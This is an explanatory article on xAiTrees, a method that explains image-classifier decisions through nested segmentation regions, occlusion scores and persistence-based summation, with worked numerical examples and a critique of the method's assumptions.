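# Explaining an image classifier by its most important regions at several levels of selectivity

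## What does it mean to explain an image classifier's decision by regions?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of labels, such as "cat", "dog" or "dishwasher". Most classifiers today are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples, and nobody can tell why they chose a particular label by reading the millions of numbers inside them. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain these decisions. One family of methods divides the picture into regions, measures how much each region affects the classifier's output, and shows the viewer the regions with the largest effect. Some methods produce a series of these pictures, each more selective than the last, going from the full scene down to one or two patches.

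*Reasoning with trees* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) introduced one such method, xAiTrees. The journal version, *Explaining with Trees*, appeared in 2026.

### What a classifier outputs

For every class on its list the network computes a raw score, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit $z$ and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

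$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes is given a photograph of a cat on a cushion beside a window, and its logits are 5.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for rabbit. The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the prediction is "cat".

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. It therefore matters whether a method explains a logit or a probability, and researchers differ in which they use. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit of the chosen class as the quantity to explain. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use probabilities to evaluate explanations, arguing that probabilities are bounded and closer to the model's actual output. Rodrigues and colleagues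 define their scores on the vector of logits.

### Pixels or regions

An attribution is a number that represents how much a pixel or region affects the model's output for a class. Sarpong and Commey describe assigning these numbers as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the parts of the input. Colouring each pixel by its attribution produces an attribution map, also known as a saliency map.

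The simplest pixel attribution is the gradient, the rate at which a class's score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Gradient maps tend to be brighter around the object, but they also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *SmoothGrad*. They tracked the gradient at a single pixel while changing a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice. The gradient fluctuated sharply, even though the network gave the correct class throughout. To smooth the maps, they averaged those of many copies of the picture with random noise added, and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

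Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the pixels scattered across a gradient map really are central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give evidence that the map's graininess is at least partly a property of the network. Many vision networks use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and its sharp corner at zero allows abrupt changes in the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how much this corner was rounded, and more rounding gave smoother raw gradient maps on every image collection they tried. If they are right, a method that smooths the map afterwards describes a smoother network than the one in use. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces high-frequency noise in gradients largely to max-pooling,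 a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and treats it as contamination to filter out. Both causes could be present in the same network, but the two papers disagree about whether smoothing the map removes contamination or information about the network.

A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels. Even if a pixel map had no noise, viewers would have to group its bright dots by eye into things they recognise, such as ears and cushions. Region methods group the pixels beforehand. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes one common unit, the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. Superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred pieces that are closer to what a person perceives. They also help when a method has to select part of an image. Keeping only the highest-scoring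 pixels can leave scattered fragments, so *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) offers a version that selects whole superpixels.

The drawback of using regions is that all the pixels in a region share one score. If a region includes the cat's paw and half the cushion, the score can't show which of them mattered. Rodrigues and colleagues note that small regions can be hard to interpret, while large ones may miss fine detail. xAiTrees avoids choosing a single size by arranging its regions in a tree, with small regions inside larger ones.

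### Hiding a region and measuring the change

The most direct way to score a region is to hide it and run the classifier again. The occlusion score of a region $R$ for a class $c$, in the form that Rodrigues and colleagues use, is the absolute change in that class's output:

$$s(R) = \left|\,\text{out}_c - \text{out}_c^{\,R\ \text{hidden}}\,\right|$$

In the invented photograph the cat logit starts at 5.0. Hiding four regions one at a time might give the following.

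| Region hidden | Cat logit afterwards | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Body | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Cushion | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Window | 5.6 | 0.6 |

The window row differs from the others because hiding the window raises the cat logit. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of that change. If the logit had risen to 8.0, the window would have scored 3.0, the same as the face, even though the window counted against the label and the face counted for it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the sign by subtracting the altered output from the original, which would give the window a score of −0.6.

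A region can have a high score even if hiding it doesn't change the prediction. If hiding a region lowered all three logits by 3, the region would score 3.0 for "cat", but the probabilities and the prediction would stay the same. The score is also specific to one class. If hiding the face lowers the dog logit from 3.0 to 2.5, the face scores 0.5 for "dog", compared with 3.0 for "cat". *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows a similar dependence on the class in a real photograph, using a related method that searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a class. When the search was run twice on the same photograph of an ice-cream sundae, with only the target class changed, it selected visibly different parts of the scene.

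### From scores to a series of pictures

An importance threshold is the score a region must reach to stay in the picture. With the scores above, a threshold of 0.5 keeps all four regions, 1.0 removes the window, 1.5 also removes the cushion, and 2.5 leaves only the face. Each resulting picture is a level, and a higher threshold gives a more selective level.

Every level lies inside the one before it. This has to happen, since a region that scores at least 2.5 also scores at least 1.5. In symbols, if $K(t)$ is the set of regions with a score of at least $t$, then

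$$t' > t \;\Rightarrow\; K(t') \subseteq K(t)$$

This argument does not depend on the classifier. If the four regions were scored by rolling dice, the pictures would still nest, and they would still narrow to a single region unless two regions tied for the top score. The smooth narrowing of a layered explanation is therefore no evidence that the scores are good. The argument does require the scores to stay fixed as the threshold rises. A method that removed the window and then scored the other three regions again could drop them in a different order.

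The same construction works on pixels. Elisha and colleagues hide the top 10% of the pixels in a map, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the class probabilities at each step. xAiTrees applies the threshold to a number it derives from the occlusion scores, and the nesting argument still holds.

A separate setting, the minimum region size, excludes any region with fewer than a given number of pixels. Rodrigues and colleagues tried minimums from 200 to 500 pixels on photographs of cats and dogs, where 500 pixels is about 1% of the image. The method applies the minimum before any threshold, so if the cat's eye covers 150 pixels and the minimum is 200, the eye cannot appear as its own region at any level, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

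### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

A score measures how far an output moved, but not whether the predicted class changed. Two simple tests check this. The exclusion test hides the selected regions, which are necessary for the prediction if the class then changes. The inclusion test hides everything else, and the selected regions are sufficient if the class stays the same.

The face in the invented photograph can be necessary for the prediction "cat" without being sufficient for it. If the face is hidden, the logits become 2.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for rabbit, so the prediction switches to "dog". If only the face is shown, the logits might be 1.9 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 2.4 for rabbit. The prediction would then be "rabbit", so "cat" also depends on something around the face.

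Conversely, a region can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of two cats logits of 6.0 for cat and 2.0 for dog. Hiding the left cat lowers the cat logit only to 5.7, because the right cat is still visible. Showing only the left cat gives a cat logit of 5.5, still well above dog. The left cat is therefore sufficient for the label but not necessary, and the same is true of the right cat. Each has an occlusion score of only 0.3, so a threshold of 1.0 would remove both from the explanation, even though hiding them together might lower the cat logit to 0.8 and change the label. A region may drop out early because another region provides the same evidence. Scoring a larger region that contains both cats would reveal the problem, which is one argument for measuring at several scales.

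Something like this gap shows up in real measurements. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rodrigues and colleagues ran both tests on LIME, a widely used region method from 2016, with a network called VGG-16 that sorts cats from dogs. Hiding LIME's regions changed the class in 7% of images, and showing only those regions changed it in 16%. For most images, then, the regions were enough to keep the label and yet the network could do without them. (The 16% flatters the regions somewhat, since with two classes to choose from, a picture with almost nothing left in it will often keep its label by luck.)

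All of these judgments depend on the fill, meaning whatever replaces the hidden pixels. When *What Pixels Are Enough?* switched from a grey fill to a blurred one, the average probability of the target class in the masked pictures rose from 0.68 to 0.93 over ten images. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that a heatmap means little unless its makers report them.

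### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person who looks at it. It can have either property without the other. Rodrigues and colleagues deliberately trained a network on pictures of dogs and cats in which every cat sat on a cushion, so the network might learn to treat the cushion as a sign of "cat". If it did, a clean outline of the cat would be a plausible but false explanation, while a highlighted cushion would be correct but look like a mistake.

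Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that visually appealing saliency maps can fail to reflect the model's parameters, a result reviewed in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). Region maps carry an extra risk because, when their borders follow visible edges, any selection of regions, even a random one, resembles a selection of objects. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) report that people preferred their region-based explanations in a study with 20 participants. This is decent evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it has no direct bearing on whether they are faithful, since someone can prefer a picture without knowing what the network computed. The exclusion and inclusion tests address only part of faithfulness, because they can show that a region affects the label but not how the network uses it.

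Rodrigues and colleagues print a layered explanation for a photograph of a cat that a network had labelled "dishwasher". The early levels keep the sink, and the most selective one keeps only the cat's dish. By construction, this means the dish scored higher than the sink on the method's own measure. A viewer will probably want to infer more, perhaps that the label would have changed without the dish, or that the network processed the sink before the dish. The central question about layered explanations is what a reader may infer from which regions drop out first, and the answer depends first on how a method draws its regions.

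## How is an image divided into nested regions?

xAiTrees fixes its list of regions before it hides any of them. The list takes the form of a segmentation tree. Each leaf of the tree is one pixel, the root is the whole image, and every node in between is a region formed by joining the smaller regions below it. A pixel on a cat's ear might belong to a region for the ear, which lies inside one for the head, which lies inside one for the cat and its cushion. Two regions in a tree are either nested or entirely separate, and they never partly overlap.

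A cut through the tree selects regions that cover the whole image without overlapping. The closer the cut is to the leaves, the finer the partition, with more and smaller regions.

### Merging the most similar neighbours

A binary partition tree is built by treating each pixel as its own region, then repeatedly merging the two most similar neighbouring regions until one remains. An image with $n$ pixels needs $n-1$ merges, so its tree has $2n-1$ nodes. Rashid and colleagues trace the structure to Salembier and Garrido's 2000 work on representing images at several scales for MPEG-7, a standard for describing multimedia content.

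*Handling and computing hierarchies with graphs* (Cousty, 2014) treats an image as a graph in which an edge links each pair of neighbouring pixels. The weight of an edge can be the difference in brightness between its two pixels. For example, in a row of six grey pixels, *a* to *f*, with brightness 20, 21, 23, 29, 32 and 41, the edges have weights 1, 2, 6, 3 and 9 from left to right. The tree is then built by taking the edges in order of weight.

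| Edge | Weight | New region | Partition after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | {a, b} | {a, b} {c} {d} {e} {f} |
| b–c | 2 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} {d} {e} {f} |
| d–e | 3 | {d, e} | {a, b, c} {d, e} {f} |
| c–d | 6 | {a, b, c, d, e} | {a, b, c, d, e} {f} |
| e–f | 9 | whole row | {a, b, c, d, e, f} |

A cut at height 4 keeps the merges with a weight of 4 or less, which leaves {a, b, c}, {d, e} and {f}. A cut at height 7 leaves {a, b, c, d, e} and {f}. The height can also vary between branches. *Optimizing Partition Trees for Segmentation* (Maggiori et al., 2015) describes segmenting several objects by choosing a different scale in each branch. The partition {a, b}, {c}, {d, e}, {f} needs a cut of this kind, because *c* joins {a, b} at height 2, before *d* joins *e* at height 3.

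In the coarse cut, pixels *a* and *e* share a region although their brightness differs by 12, while *f*, which differs from *e* by only 9, is left out. This happens because *a* and *e* are joined by a series of small steps in brightness. Perret (2015) lists this "chaining issue" as a known problem with hierarchies that merge on the smallest difference alone.

In a real image, edges form loops, so some edges link pixels that are already in the same region, and the algorithm skips them. Cousty's example of eight pixels in two rows has ten edges, of which seven cause a merge. Two regions in a photograph also usually touch along many edges, so the algorithm needs a rule for combining the weights. Higra, the software library that Rodrigues and colleagues use to build their trees, offers several rules, including one that uses the smallest weight along the border and one that uses the average. These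 two rules give the same result in a single row of pixels, where neighbouring regions touch at only one edge.

Similarity can also depend on more than the border. Rashid and colleagues define the distance between two regions by what their union would look like:

$$\text{dist} = (\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

The squared colour range is summed over the colour channels. The area term discourages large merges until the small ones are done, which helps keep the tree balanced. If two possible unions have the same shape and colour range but one covers 100 times the area, the larger one's distance is about 316 times as great. But one formula may not suit the whole tree. *Binary partition trees for object detection* (Vilaplana, Marqués and Salembier, 2008) concludes that the part that provides accuracy and the part in which a program searches for objects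 need different similarity criteria.

### Flooding a landscape

The hierarchical watershed treats edge weights as heights in a landscape. Uniform patches have low weights and form valleys, while outlines have high weights and form ridges. A minimum is an edge, or a connected group of edges with equal weight, whose neighbouring edges all have higher weights. The row of six pixels has two minima, a–b with weight 1 and d–e with weight 3.

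A region grows from each minimum. Pixel *c* joins {a, b} across a weight of 2 rather than {d, e} across a weight of 6. Pixel *f* has only one neighbour, so it joins {d, e} even though the weight between them is 9. This gives {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. The binary partition tree divided the same row into {a, b, c, d, e} and {f} because it merged the odd pixel *f* last.

With more than two valleys, the method needs an order for merging them. In *On the probabilities of hierarchical watersheds*, Maia, Cousty and colleagues (2019) define the merging as guided by a ranking of the minima. Ranking by area makes small valleys disappear first. For example, a photograph might show a lawn of 3,000 pixels, a path of 900 beside it, and a white stone of 40 on the path. The border between the lawn and the path is faint, with a weight of 5, and the border around the stone is strong, with a weight of 20. Merging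 by edge weight alone joins the lawn and the path first and the stone last. Merging by area joins the stone to the path at a height of 40, then the path to the lawn at 900.

Heights in the area version are therefore pixel counts, and a cut at 100 would remove the stone as a separate region. Ranking by volume accounts for a valley's depth as well as its size, so a small patch with a strong outline can stay separate for longer.

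Rodrigues and colleagues tried the binary partition tree and the watershed by area and by volume. Perret, Cousty and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluation of hierarchical watersheds* that a different ranking, by number of parent nodes, outperformed the other hierarchies they compared. But they tested how well the regions matched contours and objects in natural images, and a tree that does this well may not be good for explaining a classifier.

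### Visible edges or the model's attributions

All of these algorithms accept edge weights from any source. xAiTrees offers two, and the choice between them determines what counts as a region in the tree.

Human-based segmentation takes its weights from Structured Edge Detection, an algorithm trained to find outlines using photographs on which people had drawn them. Its regions tend to have recognisable shapes, such as a dish or a sink. But those shapes reflect what people regard as separate things, and a network may respond to something else, such as a texture that runs across the dish and the counter.

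Model-based segmentation replaces the edge map with a map of pixel attributions from the network under study. Rodrigues and colleagues tested four kinds:

- Saliency uses the plain gradient of the class score.
- Input×Gradient multiplies that gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of pictures running from a blank one to the real one, and multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed along the way.
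- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative signals at each ReLU.

The borders now depend on the network, but also on any faults in the attribution method. In the abstract of their 2026 version, Rodrigues and colleagues criticise Integrated Gradients for its noisy maps, yet they use those maps as one input to their trees. If the noise is an artefact, so are some of the borders. Guided Backpropagation has a different weakness: its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the upper layers of a network with random numbers in 2018. A tree built on such a map may therefore depend more on the outlines in the photograph than the label "model-based" suggests.

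Visible edges don't guarantee a region that people can interpret, either. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), volunteers classified images from isolated segments. Other people had selected some of these segments, through eye movements or drawing, and a region method called XRAI had selected others. Volunteers were slower and less accurate with the XRAI segments. For indoor scenes, XRAI tended to select single areas with clear edges, which the paper tentatively attributes to XRAI's segmentation. It also tended to select distractors, such as trees in a wheat field, so the way it ranks segments may also have contributed to the poorer results.

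The choice of tree and map strongly affects the results. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the exclusion test on every combination. The table gives the percentage of cat and dog photographs for which VGG-16's predicted class changed, using occlusion scores and a minimum region size of 200 pixels.

| Source of edge weights | Binary partition tree | Watershed by area | Watershed by volume |
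|---|---|---|---|
| Visible edges | 51 | 30 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33 | 42 | 33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 63 | 41 | 31 |
| Input×Gradient | 27 | 42 | 37 |
| Saliency | 64 | 31 | 32 |

These figures support a weaker claim than Rodrigues and colleagues' conclusion that model-based segmentation generally leads to more faithful explanations. With the binary partition tree, two of the attribution maps beat visible edges and the other two fall far behind. With the watershed by area, all four maps match or beat edges on VGG-16, but on a second network, ResNet18, all four score slightly lower than edges (30 to 32%, against 34%). The test also doesn't hold the hidden area constant, so a combination may score well partly because its regions cover more of the picture.

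The occlusion scores come from the network itself, even when the tree is built from visible edges. The source of the weights determines only which regions are candidates for scoring.

### Sets of pixels that have no node

That restriction on candidates affects every later step, because xAiTrees scores only the nodes of its tree that are large enough. A set of pixels that is not a node cannot be scored as a unit.

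The six-pixel row contains 21 unbroken stretches, counting single pixels and the whole row, but its binary partition tree has only 11 nodes. The stretch {c, d} is one of the ten missing from the tree. Suppose the classifier detects the class as long as *c* or *d* is visible. Hiding {a, b, c} or {d, e} alone then has little effect. The smallest node that contains both pixels is {a, b, c, d, e}, which gets a high score, so the explanation highlights five pixels although *c* and *d* would be enough.

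The pair {c, d} has no node because the strongest border inside that five-pixel region runs between c and d. The same will happen in photographs wherever a network relies on an outline. A narrow strip along the edge of a cat includes both fur and background, and a tree that follows visible edges puts these in different branches. The strip therefore can't be a region of its own, even if the network depends on it.

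Parts that are far apart cause a similar problem. If the two cats from the earlier example sit at opposite ends of a sofa, each may merge with the sofa before it merges with the other cat. The smallest node that contains both cats will then include the sofa too, and its score will cover all three together. A picture can still show both cats at one level, because several regions can pass the threshold, but each region must pass on its own score.

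Different trees omit different sets. The region {d, e, f} is a node of the watershed tree but not of the binary partition tree, so whether it can appear in an explanation depends on the choice of tree, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

This limit is worth accepting because it greatly reduces the search. The binary partition tree of a 224-by-224 image has 100,351 nodes, most of them tiny, whereas the number of possible sets of pixels is 2 to the power of 50,176. Vilaplana and colleagues recommend the trees for object detection for the same reason.

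### One flat partition

Standard LIME uses a single partition with no levels above or below it. The Quickshift algorithm divides the image into patches called superpixels, and LIME gives each one a single weight. In the flat partition {a, b, c}, {d, e}, {f} of the row, pixel *a* would belong to only one region, whereas in the binary partition tree it belongs to five, from {a} up to the whole row. If a patch combines a paw with half a cushion, LIME cannot weight the paw separately. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) is motivated by this weakness, since LIME's regions are fixed and a poor segmentation weakens the explanation. It replaces Quickshift's patches with ones from a large pretrained segmentation model.

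A tree depends less on one choice of scale, but its borders are just as fixed once merging ends. LIME also has an advantage over xAiTrees, which hides one node at a time. LIME hides many random combinations of patches and fits its weights to the results, so some of its trials will hide both cats and leave the sofa visible.

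## How does xAiTrees score regions and cut the scores into levels?

Once the segmentation tree T is built, xAiTrees hides each of its larger regions in turn and scores the region by how much the classifier's output changes. It then finds the regions whose scores stand out from those of their neighbours in the tree, adds up how much they stand out, and keeps the regions whose total reaches a threshold. This description follows the 2024 version of the paper by Rodrigues and colleagues.

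### One run of the classifier for each region

Scoring each region at or above the minimum size takes one run of the classifier. The number of runs depends heavily on the shape of the tree. If every merge joined two equal halves, a 224-by-224 image would have 127 regions of at least 500 pixels. If the tree grew by absorbing one pixel at a time, there would be 49,677. Real trees fall in between. Rodrigues and colleagues list computing time among the method's limitations and say that it varies with the size of the image and of the smallest region allowed.

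A tree with seven regions can illustrate every later step. The root, R, is the whole image. R splits into A and B, and each of these splits into two smaller regions.

| Region | Lies directly inside | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| R | (whole image) | 2 |
| A | R | 5 |
| A1 | A | 9 |
| A2 | A | 4 |
| B | R | 3 |
| B1 | B | 6 |
| B2 | B | 1 |

Hiding part of a region can move the output more than hiding the whole region. For example, hiding A1 might lower the output by 9 while hiding A2, the rest of A, raises it by 4, so that hiding all of A lowers it by only 5.

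### Evidence for and against the class

The occlusion score ignores the direction of a change, so two different networks can produce the seven scores above. Both start from a logit of 10 for the predicted class.

| Region hidden | Logit in network 1 | Logit in network 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| A2 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 3 |
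| B1 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| B2 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

In network 2, hiding any region lowers the logit, so every region supports the label. In network 1, A2 and everything in B count against the label. Every later step uses only the scores, so xAiTrees would draw identical pictures for the two networks. A viewer who takes the highlighted regions as reasons for the label would be wrong about B1 in network 1.

Rodrigues and colleagues say that a large difference in their formula means the model relies strongly on the region for the class. This is true only when the output falls. Keeping the sign of the difference would require no extra runs, since the classifier has already produced both outputs, and would let the method mark regions that oppose the class in another colour.

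### Scoring a region by a change of rank

xAiTrees offers a second score, CaOC, short for Class-aware Order Correlation. It comes from an earlier method by the same three researchers, Multiscale Interpretable Visualization or Ms-IV, which they introduced in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023). To compute it, the program takes a set of images and ranks them by their output for one class, from highest to lowest. It then hides a region in one of the images and ranks the set again. The score is the number of places that image has moved:

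$$\text{CaOC}(R) = \left|\,\text{position before} - \text{position after hiding } R\,\right|$$

The 2023 paper starts with a more general measure, the correlation between the two complete rankings. Since only one image has changed, it then uses a simpler measure, the difference in that image's position.

The invented cat photograph from earlier has a cat logit of 5.0. Suppose the comparison set contains six other images, with cat logits of 6.5, 5.5, 5.4, 5.2, 4.5 and 1.5. The photograph then ranks fifth of seven.

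| Region hidden | Cat logit afterwards | Occlusion score | New position | CaOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Body | 3.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Cushion | 3.9 | 1.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Window | 5.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |

CaOC in effect counts the comparison images whose outputs lie between the photograph's outputs before and after a region is hidden. The window has the lowest occlusion score but the highest CaOC, because hiding it raises the logit by only 0.6 and three comparison images have outputs in that range. Hiding the face lowers the logit by 3.0, but only one comparison image has an output in that range.

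*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* presents this as an advantage. It argues that if the altered image lands where few other images lie, the image has changed less for the model, and the region should get a lower score. This has some merit, because a change of 3.0 in a logit has no fixed meaning, and the spread of other images supplies a scale. But the scale depends on which images are in the set. Without the three images between 5.0 and 5.6, the window's CaOC would be 0.

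Rodrigues and colleagues call CaOC "globally aware" because it draws on the outputs of many images. This awareness is fairly limited, since CaOC compares the same two outputs as the plain score and uses the other images' outputs only as a scale for measuring the difference. Among regions that lower the output, one with a larger drop never gets a smaller CaOC than one with a smaller drop, though the two can tie, as the face and the cushion do. The order can reverse only between a region that lowers the output and one that raises it. CaOC is also an absolute value, so the table's last column doesn't show that the window, unlike the other regions, raises the output.

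The 2024 version of xAiTrees can, in principle, score regions with any measure that works by hiding them. According to its abstract, the 2026 version can be combined with various explanation methods.

### Finding peaks that last

Rodrigues and colleagues reject simply keeping the highest-scoring regions because there are too many of them. When a region and its parent differ by only a few pixels, hiding either one has nearly the same effect, so the top of the list can be filled with near-copies of a single important patch.

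xAiTrees instead uses a technique called shaping. Xu, Géraud and Najman proposed it in *Morphological Filtering in Shape Spaces* for a different purpose, to pick out objects in an image by measurements such as roundness. They objected that a plain threshold is applied to each region separately and ignores which regions lie inside others. Their longer paper, *Connected Filtering on Tree-Based Shape-Spaces* (2016), illustrates the problem with an image containing a light disc and a dark disc. Both discs are clearly rounder than their surroundings, but their roundness values are far apart, and a threshold loose enough to keep the light disc also keeps unwanted background shapes.

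Their remedy is to treat the tree as a landscape. Each region is a point whose height is, here, its occlusion score, and its neighbours are its parent and its children. A region that scores higher than all its neighbours is a peak. To find out how much a peak stands out, one lowers a threshold from the highest score, and each region appears when the threshold reaches its score. Regions that have appeared and are neighbours in T form a group.

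| Threshold | Region that appears | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A1 | {A1} |
| 6 | B1 | {A1} {B1} |
| 5 | A | {A1, A} {B1} |
| 4 | A2 | {A1, A, A2} {B1} |
| 3 | B | {A1, A, A2} {B1, B} |
| 2 | R | {A1, A, A2, R, B, B1} |
| 1 | B2 | all seven |

The two peaks are A1, with a score of 9, and B1, with a score of 6. When the threshold drops to 2, the whole image R appears and connects their groups. B1's peak ends there because it is the lower of the two. Its persistence is the distance between the scores where it starts and ends, 6 − 2 = 4. A1's peak is never connected to a higher one, so it lasts until the lowest score in the tree, 1, and has a persistence of 9 − 1 = 8.

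Xu and colleagues call the same quantity an extinction value and define it for valleys rather than peaks. Their procedure more or less ends with a filter that keeps only the groups whose extinction value exceeds a chosen number. Applied to the seven regions, such a filter would keep one or two peaks, depending on the number chosen.

The order in which the groups form is itself a tree, which Rodrigues and colleagues call T'. Its root is the final group, containing all seven regions, and its leaves are the two peaks. If each node of T' takes the name of the region whose appearance created it, the tree looks like this from root to leaves:

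- B2, then R, where the path divides
- from R to A2, then A, then A1
- from R to B, then B1

T and T' contain the same seven regions, but T arranges them by which region lies inside which in the image, and T' by how they connect as the threshold falls. The root of T' is the region with the lowest score, which is a small patch of the image. The two trees coincide only when each region scores higher than the region that contains it. Xu and colleagues state the equivalent condition for valleys and note that most shape measurements don't satisfy it.

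### Adding up persistence

Rodrigues and colleagues do not use persistence directly as the final score. They give each region the length of the branch of T' to which it belongs, and then sum these values from the root of T' to its leaves. In symbols, if $p(u)$ is the persistence that region $u$ takes from its branch, the total for region $v$ is

$$S(v) = \sum_{u \,\text{on the path from the root of } T' \text{ to } v} p(u)$$

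B2, R, A2, A and A1 belong to the branch of the A1 peak and take the value 8. B and B1 belong to the other branch and take the value 4. These sums follow the published description, not the program's code, which may specify details that the description leaves out.

| Region | Occlusion score | Branch persistence | Sum along the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 | 40 |
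| A | 5 | 8 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 | 32 |
| A2 | 4 | 8 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 24 |
| B1 | 6 | 4 | 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 | 24 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 8 + 8 + 4 | 20 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 8 + 8 | 16 |
| B2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The importance threshold applies to the last column, and the method lays the regions that pass it over the original image.

| Threshold | Regions kept | Visible part of the image |
|---|---|---|
| up to 8 | all seven | everything |
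| above 8, up to 16 | all except B2 | everything |
| above 16, up to 20 | A1, A, A2, B1, B | everything |
| above 20, up to 24 | A1, A, A2, B1 | A and B1 |
| above 24, up to 32 | A1, A | A |
| above 32, up to 40 | A1 | A1 |

Six sets of regions produce only four different pictures. B2 is the first region to fail the threshold, but its pixels stay visible until B also fails, because B contains B2. For the same reason, A2 stays visible as long as A does.

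The table assumes that a kept region appears whole. Rodrigues and colleagues describe superposing the retained regions, which fits this assumption, but they also say that the process gathers the importance of several scales "into the pixels". If each pixel instead took the total of the smallest region containing it, a threshold of 30 would show only A1, not all of A.

Thresholding the totals can remove regions in a different order from thresholding the plain occlusion scores. With the plain scores, the second-to-last picture would show A1 and B1, the two regions with the strongest individual effects. With the totals, it shows A. B1 is removed before A, even though hiding B1 changed the output by 6 and hiding A changed it by only 5. Hiding a region that disappears early may therefore have had more effect than hiding one that remains.

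### What the summation builds in

Persistence is never negative, so the totals never fall along a path from the root of T' towards a peak. Part of the layering therefore comes from the summation itself. Along any single path, the totals rank the regions in the same order as their occlusion scores do, and the peak is the last region to disappear. The two rankings can differ only for regions on different paths.

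That comparison depends partly on how many regions each path contains. Suppose the tree had three more regions between B and B1, each slightly smaller than the one before, with scores of 4, 5 and 5.5. Each would add 4 to the path, so B1's total would rise from 24 to 36 and overtake A's 32, even though the original seven occlusion scores would be unchanged. Trees that grow by absorbing small pieces contain many such near-copies, so the repetition that made plain thresholding unattractive also raises the total of whichever patch has the most near-copies.

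The totals also no longer measure changes in the classifier's output. Hiding A1 changed the logit by 9, but A1's total is 40. Totals from different images cannot be compared, because their trees will differ in the number of regions and the length of their paths.

Hiding the whole image may have the largest effect of all. If R scored 12 instead of 2, for example, it would become a peak and receive a total of 55, against 48 for A1. Every threshold that kept anything would then keep R, and the picture would show the entire image at every level. The layered pictures in the 2024 version do narrow, so either small regions outscored the whole image in those cases or the program leaves out the root, an exception the description does not mention. Rodrigues and colleagues know that methods in general may select the entire image, so their tests include a measure of effect per hidden pixel.

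### The dog and its owner

Rodrigues and colleagues justify the summation with the example of a photograph of a dog and its owner. If a network that recognises dogs depends mainly on eyes, persistence alone might highlight the owner's eyes as well as the dog's. The researchers argue that only the dog's eyes should matter in an unbiased network. The summation is meant to correct this by ensuring that "smaller segments inherit the importance of their parent nodes". The dog's face is important to the network and the owner's is not, so the dog's eyes should gain importance from the face around them and score higher than the owner's.

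The seven regions contain a counterexample. A2 lies inside A in the image but has a total of 24, while A has 32. The sum runs along T', where A2 is nearer the root, so A2 adds to A's total and not the other way round. B2 also adds to every region's total, even though it is the least important region and does not overlap with A or its parts.

Inheritance works in the intended direction for some regions. A1 is a peak with nothing inside it, so its only neighbour in T is A, and A must be the next region on its path in T'. The same would be true of a pair of eyes that formed a single region inside a face. But the amount the eyes inherit from the face is the persistence of the face's branch, which comes from the branch's peak, in this case the eyes. The face's own occlusion score is not included in the sum.

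Suppose only five regions of the photograph pass the minimum size: the whole image, the two faces directly inside it, and a pair of eyes inside each face. The owner's eyes score 9 and the dog's eyes score 8, but the summation should reverse that order.

| Region | Occlusion score | Total if the owner's face scores 3 | Total if the owner's face scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's eyes | 9 | 21 | 16 |
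| Owner's face | 3 or 1 | 14 | 8 |
| Dog's eyes | 8 | 19 | 29 |
| Dog's face | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| Whole image | 2 | 7 | 15 |

When the owner's face scores 3, the owner's eyes still have a higher total than the dog's eyes, although the dog's face scores more than twice as much as the owner's. In this arrangement, the dog's face could have any score between 2 and 8 without changing any of the totals. When the owner's face scores 1, the dog's eyes have a much higher total, which is what Rodrigues and colleagues want. This happens because the owner's face now scores below the whole image, so the whole image joins the dog's branch, and the path to the dog's eyes has four regions while the path to the owner's eyes has two. The procedure therefore sometimes gives the intended result, but it does so through the order in which regions connect and the number of regions on each path, without comparing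 the two faces.

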